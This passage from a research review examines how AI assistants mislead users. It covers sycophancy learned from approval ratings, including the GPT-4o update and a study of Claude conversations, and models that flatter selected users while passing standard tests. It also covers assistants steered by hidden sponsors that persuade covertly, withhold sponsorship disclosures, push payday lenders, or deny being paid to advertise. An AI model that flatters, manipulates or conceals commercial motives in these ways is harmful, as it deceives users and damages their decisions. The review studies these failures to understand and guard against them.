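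Asking for honesty hardly helped. The model's approval of blamed posters rose by 11 points when their posts ended with a request to be told directly if they were wrong, and by 13 points without it.

When the researchers told the model during training what each user wanted, it learned to target particular users, as in the therapy experiment. It sided with at least 96% of posters who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others. Standard tests again did not detect the change.

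### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's GPT-4o is a case with real users. It powered ChatGPT in April 2025, when 500 million people used the service each week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's fullest account of what went wrong is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update, which reached all users on 25 April, combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

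The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI had tested the update in three main ways. It did well on automated tests of behaviour, but none of those required for a launch measured flattery. Some expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly off", though nobody had asked them to look for flattery. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, which persuaded OpenAI to launch it.

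The trial with users was badly suited to catching this problem because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, and it had just trained the update to earn more of them. The company has since promised to test for flattery before each launch and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to delay.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment. It didn't report how much each change contributed, so the episode doesn't show how much flattery results from thumbs-up ratings alone. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, considered it "risky" to include these ratings at all.

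### What 1.5 million Claude conversations contain

The largest study of how assistants mislead people in practice comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the University of Toronto. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had language models classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of risk:

- **Distorted beliefs:** for example, Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot.
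- **Distorted value judgments:** the user leaves it to Claude to decide what is right or who is a bad person.
- **Distorted actions:** the user hands over decisions that depend on their own values, such as what to write to a partner.

Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The rates for value judgments and actions were lower, but both were above 1 in 10,000. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. They found such signs for beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and for actions in about 1 in 5,600. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never go back and say so.

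These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk also varies by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

Claude distorted beliefs more often by confirming what users already suspected than by inventing facts, which it seldom did. Users asked for the confirmation and then built on Claude's answer.

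Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Thumbs-up ratings were more common than average in conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions, and in those where users had visibly adopted a false belief. They were much less common than average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, probably because those signs often include regret. Users therefore seem to rate harmful conversations higher than average unless they notice the harm.

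This evidence is limited because few people rate conversations, and nobody knows how those who do would have rated a more candid reply. Developers also combine ratings with other signals. When the researchers used one of Anthropic's own reward models to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the share of replies that supported a distortion barely changed. The reward model neither favoured nor penalised such replies, whereas users seem to rate them more highly.

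Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. A shift towards riskier topics doesn't fully explain the rise, because the share also rose within those topics. New Claude models came out around that time, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The study can't separate these explanations, and it doesn't show that training on approval caused any of the distortions.

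### Flattery in 2026 models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta measured flattery in 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to get a model to agree with a claim that it should question or correct. The models agreed between 0.18% and 47.88% of the time, so heavy flattery is avoidable, at least on this test.

The models flattered more when given a one-paragraph profile of the message's supposed author. The average rate rose by 7 percentage points, and every model's rate increased, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. OpenAI had reported that memory sometimes made flattery worse in ChatGPT but had no evidence of a broad effect. The Meta results suggest a broad effect, although the profiles were invented and real ones may be sparser or less relevant.

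Models also wrongly agreed more often with users who seemed closed to disagreement (34% of messages) than with users who seemed open to it (14%).

Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, is "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6 in avoiding flattery. But the newer model is slightly more likely to be too discouraging or moralizing, so a developer shouldn't simply minimize agreement.

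Shapira and colleagues propose a more precise correction that subtracts a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief. In the earlier example, where agreeing replies scored 1 point too high, a penalty of 1 point would keep the rate of agreement at 20%. They prove that the right penalty stops flattery from increasing while changing the trained model as little as possible. But the developer needs a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and agreement with them. Zhang and colleagues tried penalties of their own design, and the results varied from one training run to the next.

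Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers picked 20 values likely to cause this problem and trained a small model with the instructions for each. On average, the trained models wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite value. Training on randomly chosen values increased wrongful agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

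### Learning from misleading payoffs

A user could treat different assistants, or different ways of asking, as options and use a no-regret method to learn which work best. But the method's guarantee covers only the payoffs the user records, and an assistant can influence those.

Suppose a user needs 100 bookings and can choose between two assistants, and 20 of the bookings will fail with either one. A successful booking is worth $10 to the user, and a failure the assistant admits at once is worth nothing. A failure the user discovers on the day of travel costs $20.

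| | Candid assistant | Assistant that hides failures |
|---|---|---|
| Value the user records straight away | $800 | $1,000 |
| True value | $800 | $400 |

A user who learns from first impressions will come to prefer the assistant that hides failures. If they choose it every time, their own records show no external regret, but they end up $400 worse off than if they had always chosen the candid one. Unlike a feed that changes people's tastes, this assistant changes only what users think they got. Waiting for the outcome before recording a payoff would solve the problem for bookings. Waiting helps less with personal beliefs, because most of the Claude users who adopted false beliefs showed no sign of doubting them later.

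The assistant also reads the user's message before it replies. This has a limited effect on external regret, because between updates a model without memory responds to each way of asking according to a fixed rule, and the user can learn by trial which way works best. With memory, replies also depend on earlier conversations, and the user can keep policy regret low only if those conversations eventually stop affecting the replies.

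Reading the message also weakens the protection that private information provides, because an assistant that can infer who wants validation can treat each kind of user differently. In the thumbs-up example, when a quarter of users want validation, this raises the maximum number of thumbs-up the assistant can receive per 100 replies from 45 to 60.

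## Shopping assistants with a hidden sponsor

Training on approval can produce an assistant that misleads people without anyone intending it, but advertising gives an operator a reason to steer people on purpose. In May 2025, Google extended advertising to the desktop version of AI Overviews, the summaries on its search page, and by December it had added eleven more countries. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) says that OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, and that within six weeks they were reportedly earning about $100 million a year. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) noted that Microsoft's Copilot and Quora's Poe were already using people's chat history to choose ads in 2024.

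An advertisement can appear beside an assistant's answer or change the answer itself. Most research is about advertisements that change the answer. In these studies, the researchers added the sponsors themselves, so the results show what a hidden sponsor can achieve but not how often companies allow one.

### An adviser with a hidden score

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people three hypothetical decisions each and an adviser based on GPT-4o. Some participants chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss drug and an online clothes shop. Others decided how to handle low self-esteem, a fight with a friend and criticism at work. Each decision had four options, one designed to be best and three to be harmful. The harmful purchases were a product that probably didn't exist, one that exceeded the user's needs and budget,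 and one that looked cheap but required a subscription.

Participants rated the options before and after talking to the adviser for at least ten turns. The researchers told one adviser to act in the user's interest. They gave another a secret score to maximize: 100 points for getting the user to prefer a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones, and none for the best option. A third adviser had the same scoring system and a list of psychological tactics. All three had the participant's personality profile.

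| | Neutral adviser | Hidden score | Hidden score and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchases** | | | |
| Switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Found the adviser helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| **Personal problems** | | | |
| Switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
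| Switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Found the adviser helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

*PNAS* published the experiment in September 2026. In that version, a misaligned adviser multiplied the odds of preferring an inferior option by about five to eight, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and they can make an effect sound larger than it is. In the table, the rise from 12.8% to 42.3% is a fivefold increase in the odds but only a 3.3-fold increase in the number of people.

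The tactics did not measurably increase the adviser's influence, and they may have made people more suspicious. Suspicion rose from 13.2% to 28.9%, but each of the six groups had only about 39 people, so that is a difference of about six people.

The neutral adviser's results are a reason for caution, because more than a quarter of its users' purchase decisions moved to a harmful option. The figure in the preprint's abstract is higher, at 35.8%. Either GPT-4o gave poor advice without any hidden aim, or some participants disagreed with the researchers about which option was best. The gap between the advisers is still too large for either possibility to explain. However, the decisions were hypothetical, and people might be more careful with their own money.

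### Persuasion and placement

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book that they expected to receive, whereas participants in the *PNAS* study only stated preferences. The catalogue contained 5,495 titles. The researchers randomly assigned "sponsored" status to a fifth of the titles that each person saw. One group used a search page, and the others each chatted with one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

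The last column combines whether people noticed any bias with whether they correctly picked out the promoted titles. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the shop promoted sponsored titles | Chose a sponsored title | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored titles first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored titles first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
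| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random choice would have produced 20%, so putting sponsored titles first had little effect in either format. Telling the model to persuade made a large difference, and the five models persuaded about equally well.

The models seldom invented facts. They wrote 67 more words about a sponsored title than about the others, and related it more often to what the reader had said. They also added caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored title in conversations with more of these caveats and flat descriptions, even compared with conversations with more praise. But the models chose their tactics in response to each reader, so this doesn't prove that the caveats caused the choice.

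The labels and warning lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. In the theory of persuasion, a user who knows the adviser's rule discounts its advice accordingly, but the label only showed readers which titles had a sponsor, not how the model would describe the rest. Telling the model to hide its aim reduced the sponsor's sales by about a third but roughly halved the detection score. An operator worried about its reputation might accept that trade.

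It is harder to say whether the readers were worse off. The researchers offered everyone $1 in place of the book, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. They interpret this as evidence that persuasion created real conviction. But the average book cost $7.40 and most people preferred a dollar, so not many can have valued their choice highly. The test would also miss any fall in a book's value to the reader that didn't cross $1, such as from $5 to $2 or from 80 cents to 20.

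After the researchers revealed which titles were sponsored, the share of participants who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and by 1 point in the search group. Some of that drop may be due to annoyance at the trick. The experiment shows that participants were steered, but it offers only weak evidence that they were harmed, which manipulation requires.

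### When an operator only suggests a favour

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour a sponsor when they have a choice. It used 23 models as assistants on a travel site, with instructions that encouraged them to favour certain airlines but did not require it. When a user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored one or a similar one at little more than half the price. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

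In another test, the user asked to book a particular flight, and the researchers checked whether the model mentioned a sponsored alternative and disclosed the sponsorship. They also gave models a maths problem that the models could solve without help, with a study service as the sponsor. Finally, a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost.

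| | Claude 4.5 Opus | GPT-5.1 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | 28% | 50% | 83% |
| Didn't disclose the sponsorship of an alternative it raised | 98% | 89% | 37% |
| Promoted a study service the user didn't need | 25% | 0% | 47% |
| Promoted a payday lender | 0–1% | 71% | At least 60% |

No model did best on every test. Claude almost never promoted the lender, but when it brought up a sponsored flight, it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 left out the study service and promoted the lender. Developers can't assume that a model that behaves well with one product will protect users from another.

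Under the payday instruction, models were to promote the lenders only when necessary for the user's benefit, but nine of the ten tested still promoted them at least 60% of the time. Maier and colleagues repeated the test and counted a promotion in 958 of 1,000 replies from ten openly available models and in all 200 replies from two older OpenAI models. They counted by keyword, so a warning against payday loans would also have counted as a promotion. After reading 30 replies, they put this error below 2%, but a sample of 30 with no errors can't rule out a rate of nearly 10%. Even at that rate, most of the replies they counted would be real promotions.

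### Charging people who can afford it

The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed better off. Wu and colleagues found that the models recommended it 64% of the time when details in the message suggested a privileged user, and 49% of the time when they suggested a disadvantaged one.

To separate the user's interests from the operator's, the researchers described the probability of a sponsored recommendation as

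σ(α + β(cₙ − cₛ)/w + γrcₛ)

Here cₛ and cₙ are the prices of the sponsored and ordinary flights, w is the user's wealth, and r is the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model with a high β takes account of how much the extra cost matters to the user, and one with a high γ takes account of the commission.

Most models' recommendations depended more consistently on the user's wealth than on the commission. In a repeat of this test by Maier and colleagues, GPT-3.5 recommended the more expensive flight to 10% of users with $500 and 88% of users with $200,000 when the commission was 10%. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rates by no more than 7 percentage points.

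These models therefore don't behave like the profit-maximizing system in the theory, whose recommendations would depend heavily on the commission. They seem to follow the suggestion when the user appears able to afford the cost. An operator could train a model to respond to commissions, so the current behavior gives users little lasting protection.

The operator can also tell a model to consider only the customer. This instruction reduced sponsored recommendations in many models, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually made them more often, at rates often over 90%. Wu and colleagues don't explain why.

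### What a user can say to the assistant

Adding a short request to the user's message worked better. Maier and colleagues tested four such requests, one at a time, and measured how often the ten open models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| Request | Sponsored recommendations |
|---|---|
| None | 46.9% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% |
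| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% |

Telling the model to pick the cheapest flight was nearly as effective alone as when combined with a request for a table, though the paper's title attributes the effect to the table. A user who states a rule leaves the model little to decide. Stating a rule is easy with two similar flights, but much harder with novels, where a reader depends on the descriptions to know what they want.

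The rates also depend on which model scores the replies. Three language models scored the same set of replies, all written without an added request, and put the sponsored share at 47%, 65% and 71%. Their estimates of the requests' effect were close, so the improvement is more certain than the sponsored share without a request.

### Advertisements written into the answer

A sponsor can also appear in conversations that aren't about shopping. Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and worked a relevant product into its replies. It inferred each user's interests and personality from the chat, then drew a product at random from ten simulated bidders. In the study, 179 people spent about half an hour on writing and planning tasks with the chatbot, which ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o and showed no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements, or advertisements with a "Sponsored" link.

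Most people who received advertisements noticed brand names, but many took them for ordinary suggestions or references. GPT-4o users who received unlabelled advertisements rated the chatbot as more credible and helpful than those who received none. The groups had only about 30 people each, so the increase is uncertain, but there is no sign that the advertisements put people off before they knew about them. Once they knew, many called the practice manipulative.

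About half of the people shown a "Sponsored" link didn't notice it, and at most four clicked on it. Around 18 asked the chatbot about the advertisements instead, and one reported that the chatbot denied being paid to advertise. In another case, the chatbot wrote a cover letter that praised the design service Canva, presenting the advertisement to an employer as the applicant's own words.

These models are now old, and the study measured opinions more than choices.

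### Steering by questions

An assistant can also steer the user before it recommends anything. *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) studies an assistant that divides a set of items into groups and asks which group the user wants. The user doesn't know what each item is worth, but learns the average value of each group and picks the group with the highest average. The assistant then divides that group, and so on until one item is left.

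As an invented example, suppose an assistant sells four pairs of headphones.

| Headphones | Value to the shopper, after the price | Assistant's commission |
|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $1 |
| B | $50 | $10 |
| C | $20 | $5 |
| D | $10 | $2 |

If the assistant first asks the shopper to choose between "A or B" and "C or D", the groups are worth $75 and $15 on average, so the shopper picks the first group and then A. But the assistant can instead ask, "Do you want B, or something else?", without saying anything false or hiding any product. The other three products are worth $43 on average, less than B, so the shopper takes B and ends up $50 worse off than with A.

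This steering has a limit. The average value of the shopper's group cannot fall from one question to the next, so the shopper always ends up with an item worth at least the average of the whole set. Here that average is $45, which rules out C and D.

Suppose now that the assistant doesn't know what the items are worth to the shopper. Banchio and colleagues prove that its best approach, judged by the worst case, is to propose single items in a random order that favours the profitable ones. It chooses the probabilities pᵢ of proposing each item first so that

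pᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)πₘᵢₙ/πᵢ

is the same for every item it might propose. In this formula, πᵢ is the commission on item i and πₘᵢₙ is the lowest commission. In the example, it proposes B first 49% of the time, C 43% and D 8%. This guarantees it at least 54% of the commission it could earn if it knew the shopper's values. For n items the guarantee is always at least 1/(n − 1), but it protects the assistant's earnings, not the user.

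If the assistant proposes B first, the shopper takes it. If it proposes C or D, the shopper refuses and ends up with A, whatever the assistant asks next. The shopper therefore gains about $75 on average from an assistant that doesn't know their tastes, and $50 from one that does. An assistant that infers tastes from earlier conversations can use them to leave the shopper worse off without changing any price.

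The shopper never regrets an answer, because the next question always offers something at least as good on average as the groups they turned down. But they have external regret of $50 compared with choosing A. The model assumes that the shopper considers only the current question, whereas a more suspicious shopper might ask what "something else" includes.

### A question that leaves something out

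Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested whether a question alone can steer a shopper when the recommendation is honest. One language model asked a simulated shopper which of two features mattered more. A second model recommended a product using the catalogue and the shopper's truthful answer, without knowing which product was sponsored.

In one example, headphones A and B score 9 and 4 out of 10 on a feature we can call sound, 4 and 10 on comfort, and 6 each on battery life. A costs $103 and B costs $114. If B is the sponsor's product, it helps the sponsor if the recommender asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who gives sound 68% of the weight, comfort 22% and battery life 10% truthfully answers "comfort". The recommender then picks B, which is worth 0.525 to this shopper on Li's scale, compared with 0.760 for A. A shopper who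 cares mainly about comfort would give the same answer, and B would be the right choice for them.

Across 40 cases, the recommender picked the sponsored product 40% of the time after a neutral question. Telling the questioner that the platform would benefit from a sponsored choice did not change this rate. Telling it to leave out the rival's main strength raised the rate to 70%, which left the shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. A language model checked 20 of these recommendations and found them all consistent with the conversation, because the problem was an omitted question.

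The experiment involved no real shoppers, and the six product types had almost the same numbers. It shows that a biased question can work, but the mild incentive had no effect, which suggests that assistants don't necessarily ask such questions unprompted.

### A certificate on worst-case regret

Li also tried to detect when an answer reveals too little to support a recommendation. Write U(a′, θ) for the value of option a′ to a shopper whose preference weights are θ. The worst-case regret of recommending a is

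R(a) = max_θ [ max_a′ U(a′, θ) − U(a, θ) ]

where θ covers all weights that fit the shopper's answer, and the options include buying nothing. The method finds the recommendation with the smallest R(a) and certifies it if the result is at most 0.05.

In the headphones example, a shopper who prefers comfort to battery life might still care only about sound, in which case B would be 0.53 worse than A. Or they might care only about comfort, in which case A would be 0.57 worse than B. The method therefore certifies neither. If the assistant had asked whether sound or comfort mattered more and the shopper had said "sound", A could be at most about 0.02 worse than B, and the method would certify A.

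Of the 40 cases, the assistant could certify its recommendation in 34 after a neutral question but only 16 after a biased one. When it couldn't certify a recommendation, it also asked a neutral question. This reduced average regret to 0.0008, the same as starting with a neutral question. The two products differed on only two features, so a question comparing those features gave the recommender nearly all the information it needed. The certificate's main effect was to add a second question in 60% of the biased cases.

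The certificate might be more useful when a user can't control the first question, but it requires a correct formula for what the user values. Li made up that formula, but a real shop would have to estimate it.

### Could a shopper learn to avoid the sponsor?

A shopper could choose among three ways of shopping: accepting the assistant's pick, asking it for a table, or using a search page. Suppose they make ten large purchases a year for five years, each with a payoff between $0 and $100. If they learned what all three ways would have produced each time, exponential weights would limit their expected regret to about $30 per purchase. In practice they learn only the result of the way they used, which raises the bound to about $68. Actual losses may be much smaller, but a no-regret guarantee gives this shopper little protection.

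As with the assistant that hid failed bookings, ratings have to wait until users know what a purchase was worth. For example, a $60 fitness tracker with an $8 monthly subscription becomes more expensive than a $120 one only in the eighth month, so a rating in the first week would not reflect the extra cost. Most participants in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues found even the misaligned advisers helpful.

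The researchers in the e-book experiment chose the sponsored titles at random, so the extra praise was unrelated to quality. With enough accurate feedback, regular customers might learn to ignore the praise. The assistant could then regain some influence by promoting sponsored titles only to readers likely to enjoy them. The experiment covered a single session, so we don't know how quickly readers would become sceptical.

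Past experience is also a less useful guide to how an assistant will behave when it adapts to each message. An assistant that was honest about a cheap cable may promote a sponsor when the same person mentions a well-paid job and asks about flights. Shoppers could leave such details out, but they can't be sure whether that will make the assistant promote sponsors less or more. For example, when users had asked for a non-sponsored flight, Llama 4 Maverick with step-by-step reasoning brought up the sponsored alternative more often with disadvantaged users than with privileged ones.

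A program that shops for thousands of people could pool their results and learn much faster than any one of them, though it would still need to find out how the products turned out. Someone in financial trouble who takes out one payday loan has no time to learn, so their protection depends on whether the model recommends the lender.

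## Competition between assistants as a protection

A user who suspects an assistant has a hidden sponsor can consult another assistant. If the two sponsors are rivals, each loses when users follow the other's biased advice, so each may gain by offering better advice. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) works out when this rivalry serves a user as well as a single assistant that shares the user's aims would.

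### Biases that cancel

Write u(a, y) for the user's payoff from action a when the facts are y, and Uᵢ(a, y) for what the same outcome is worth to the owner of assistant i. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The theory requires a constant c and a set of weights wᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, such that for every action and all possible facts

|Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

The guarantee holds even if every assistant is badly biased, as long as some weighted mixture of their aims comes within ε of the user's. The user doesn't need to know the weights, which are used only in the proofs.

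The paper's main example is a doctor who consults assistants sponsored by rival drug makers. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a patient gains 10 from the drug that suits them and 6 from the other. Each assistant's payoff is the patient's gain, plus 3 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug or minus 3 if she prescribes the rival's.

| Drug that suits the patient | Drug prescribed | Doctor | Assistant A | Assistant B | Average of A and B |
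|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 | 13 | 7 | 10 |
| A | B | 6 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| B | A | 6 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| B | B | 10 | 7 | 13 | 10 |

Each assistant does better when the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug, even to patients the drug doesn't suit. But the biases cancel in the average, which equals the doctor's payoff in every row, so ε is zero. Biases of different sizes can also cancel, as biases of 3 and 1 would with weights of 1/4 and 3/4.

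Suppose drug A suits 60% of patients and drug B suits the rest, but only the assistants can tell which patients are which. Without advice, the doctor prescribes A to everyone and averages 8.4. If assistant A is the only adviser, it gains most by revealing nothing. If assistant B is the only adviser, it gains most by recommending drug B to 80 of every 100 patients, the 40 whom the drug suits and 40 of the others, like the persuasive shopping assistant earlier. In both cases the doctor still averages 8.4, although honest advice would give her 10.

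Consulting both assistants helps only if their owners respond to each other. If each assistant behaves as though it were the only one, A adds nothing to what B reveals. Collina and colleagues make the same point with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. After hearing both, the judge scores 5/3 out of a possible 2, which is no better than convicting everyone.

### Testing every assistant and using the best

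The most general guarantee covers a user who tests all the assistants and then uses only the one with the best average result. The owners know she will do this and commit to their assistants' behaviour in advance. In an equilibrium, no owner can gain by changing only their own assistant.

With honest advice, assistant A's payoff would average 10.6 and assistant B's 9.4, and the mean of the two is 10. The assistants' payoffs always average the same as the doctor's, so if she ended up with less than 10, at least one assistant would be earning less than it would under honest advice. Its owner could switch to honest advice, the doctor would choose that assistant, and the owner would gain. Therefore, no outcome that gives the doctor less than 10 can be an equilibrium.

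For example, if the doctor uses assistant A and prescribes drug A to everyone, assistant B averages 5.4. Assistant B would win the doctor over by giving honest advice, which would raise its average to 9.4.

When the biases cancel only to within ε, the proof incurs that error twice, so the user gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned assistant would give her. The proof assumes that owners care what the user does even when she uses a rival's assistant. This fits drug makers, who lose a sale when the doctor prescribes something else.

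A user who consults every assistant before each decision has the same guarantee, with the added condition that a perfectly aligned assistant could have taught her the best action. Without that condition, the effect of honest advice might depend on which assistant gave it, because she would combine it with what the others said.

Collina and colleagues also cover a user who makes mistakes. She honestly tells the assistants what payoff she currently expects from each action, then picks an action with probability proportional to e^(λ × its estimated payoff), so worse actions are less likely but still possible. An aligned assistant needs only to teach her roughly what each action is worth. They show that it can do this if her information and the assistants' information overlap enough that learning one makes the other less valuable.

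This last guarantee is too weak to be useful in practice. Even with two actions and biases that cancel exactly, the paper's formula rules out a loss of half the possible payoff only after more than 10¹⁹ rounds of conversation.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), by four of the five researchers, extends the theory to many users. If owners can give each user a different assistant, every user is protected under a similar condition, and only some of the owners need to satisfy it. If each owner must offer everyone the same assistant, the protection can fail. In one example, two users need the same information. Each owner would like to inform one of them but gains more by keeping the other ignorant, so neither owner reveals anything. Personalization therefore helps users here, though it hurt the headphone shopper in the previous section, whose only assistant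 knew her tastes.

### Evidence that mixtures come closer

To test the condition on ethical judgements, Collina and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score 1,000 moral scenarios as an everyday person with common sense. These scores represented the user's payoffs, and scores from 100 rewordings of the same instructions represented the assistants. The best weighted mixture of the assistants' scores had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single assistant's.

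In the film test, the user's payoffs were real viewers' average ratings, and the assistants were 100 prompts describing a typical viewer. The best mixture of assistants cut the error by about 71%, or 75% if the weights didn't have to add up to 1. A plain average of the assistants did worse than the best single assistant, so the choice of weights matters.

The researchers compared nine language models with individual Americans' answers to opinion polls, sampling 50 people from each of four surveys. Mixtures of the models again came closer to people's answers than the best single model did.

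These tests are encouraging, but they are easier to pass than the condition itself, which limits the gap for every action and all possible facts, not just on average. They also compare opinions and ratings, while the theorem depends on what owners gain from users' choices. A model's film ratings can match a user's even if the model's owner earns more from some films than others.

In simulations with up to six assistants, the user's payoff in the worst equilibrium for her never fell below the guaranteed level and was usually higher. In many cases, adding a second assistant made a large difference.

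One of their test cases has three situations. In each, the best action is worth 0.92 to the user and a safe action is worth 0.78. Three of the assistants each gain from the best action in one situation, but do better when the user takes the safe action in the other two. If the situations are equally likely, the user's worst equilibrium payoff is 0.83 with the first assistant alone, 0.87 with two and 0.92 with all three.

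### Biases that assistants share

If the maker of drug A sponsored both of the doctor's assistants, both could stay silent, and neither would gain by speaking up. She would be back at 8.4, and adding ten more assistants with the same sponsor wouldn't help. No weighting of the assistants can cancel a bias that they all share in the same direction. Flattery may be such a bias, since many developers train on users' approval, although the amount of flattery varies widely between models.

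Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At that correlation, averaging three equally accurate models reduces the typical error by only about 8%, whereas it would fall by 42% if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more highly correlated errors, even when the models come from different companies.

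Shared ignorance doesn't invalidate the theorem, because the theorem compares the user's result with that of an aligned assistant that has the same information. But these findings cast doubt on one of the paper's reasons for expecting biases to cancel, which is that developers aim to serve the user's interests but make independent errors.

### Too few assistants

Even when the assistants' payoffs differ from the user's in independent ways, it may take many assistants for the differences to cancel out. With three actions and three possible states of the facts, the paper's formula gives 295 as the number of assistants needed for a plain average of their payoffs to be 95% certain to fall within 0.1 of the user's payoff for every action and state. Well-chosen weights can reduce that number, and two assistants are enough when their sponsors are direct rivals.

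The condition is also stricter than necessary. Suppose a generic drug that nobody sponsors suits some of the doctor's patients, and both sponsors lose 3 when she prescribes it. The biases no longer cancel exactly, but she still gets the best result in equilibrium. If a patient who needs the generic drug is getting one sponsor's drug, the other sponsor gains by correcting the mistake.

### Collusion

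The proofs cover only cases where one owner changes its behaviour while the others keep theirs. In the original doctor example, collusion that hurt the doctor would also lower the two assistants' combined payoff, which is twice hers.

This changes if the stakes are unequal and the companies can pay each other. Suppose a prescription adds or subtracts 9 for maker A and 3 for maker B. Weights of 1/4 and 3/4 still cancel the biases. But when a patient who needs drug B gets drug A instead, maker A gains 14 and maker B loses 10. Maker A could pay maker B 12 per patient to keep quiet. Both companies would then be better off, and the doctor would lose 4.

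Software may also learn to collude without an explicit agreement. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), earlier experiments found that language models that set prices collude under various instructions, but those experiments mostly used nearly identical agents in simple markets. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learn strategies that together exploit the biases of shopping assistants.

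### Users who can't tell which assistant is best

The guarantee for choosing the best assistant assumes that the user knows how well each one would serve her on average. If two assistants differ by a tenth of the maximum payoff, she would need about 300 cases with each, by a standard statistical bound, to be 95% sure of ranking them correctly. A hospital could run such a trial, but a person choosing a mortgage couldn't.

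Users' impressions are a poor guide to which assistant is better. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared a chatbot with a more flattering version of it. On tasks with a right answer, the flattering version reduced people's errors less, though the difference was not always significant, and raised their confidence more. A user who chose between the two by how confident they felt would therefore choose the worse one.

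Warning users about flattery may reduce false beliefs without preventing them all. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users who reason perfectly and suspect that a chatbot may flatter them. They became convinced of false beliefs much less often than unsuspecting users, but some still did.

### Assistants that behave differently during a trial

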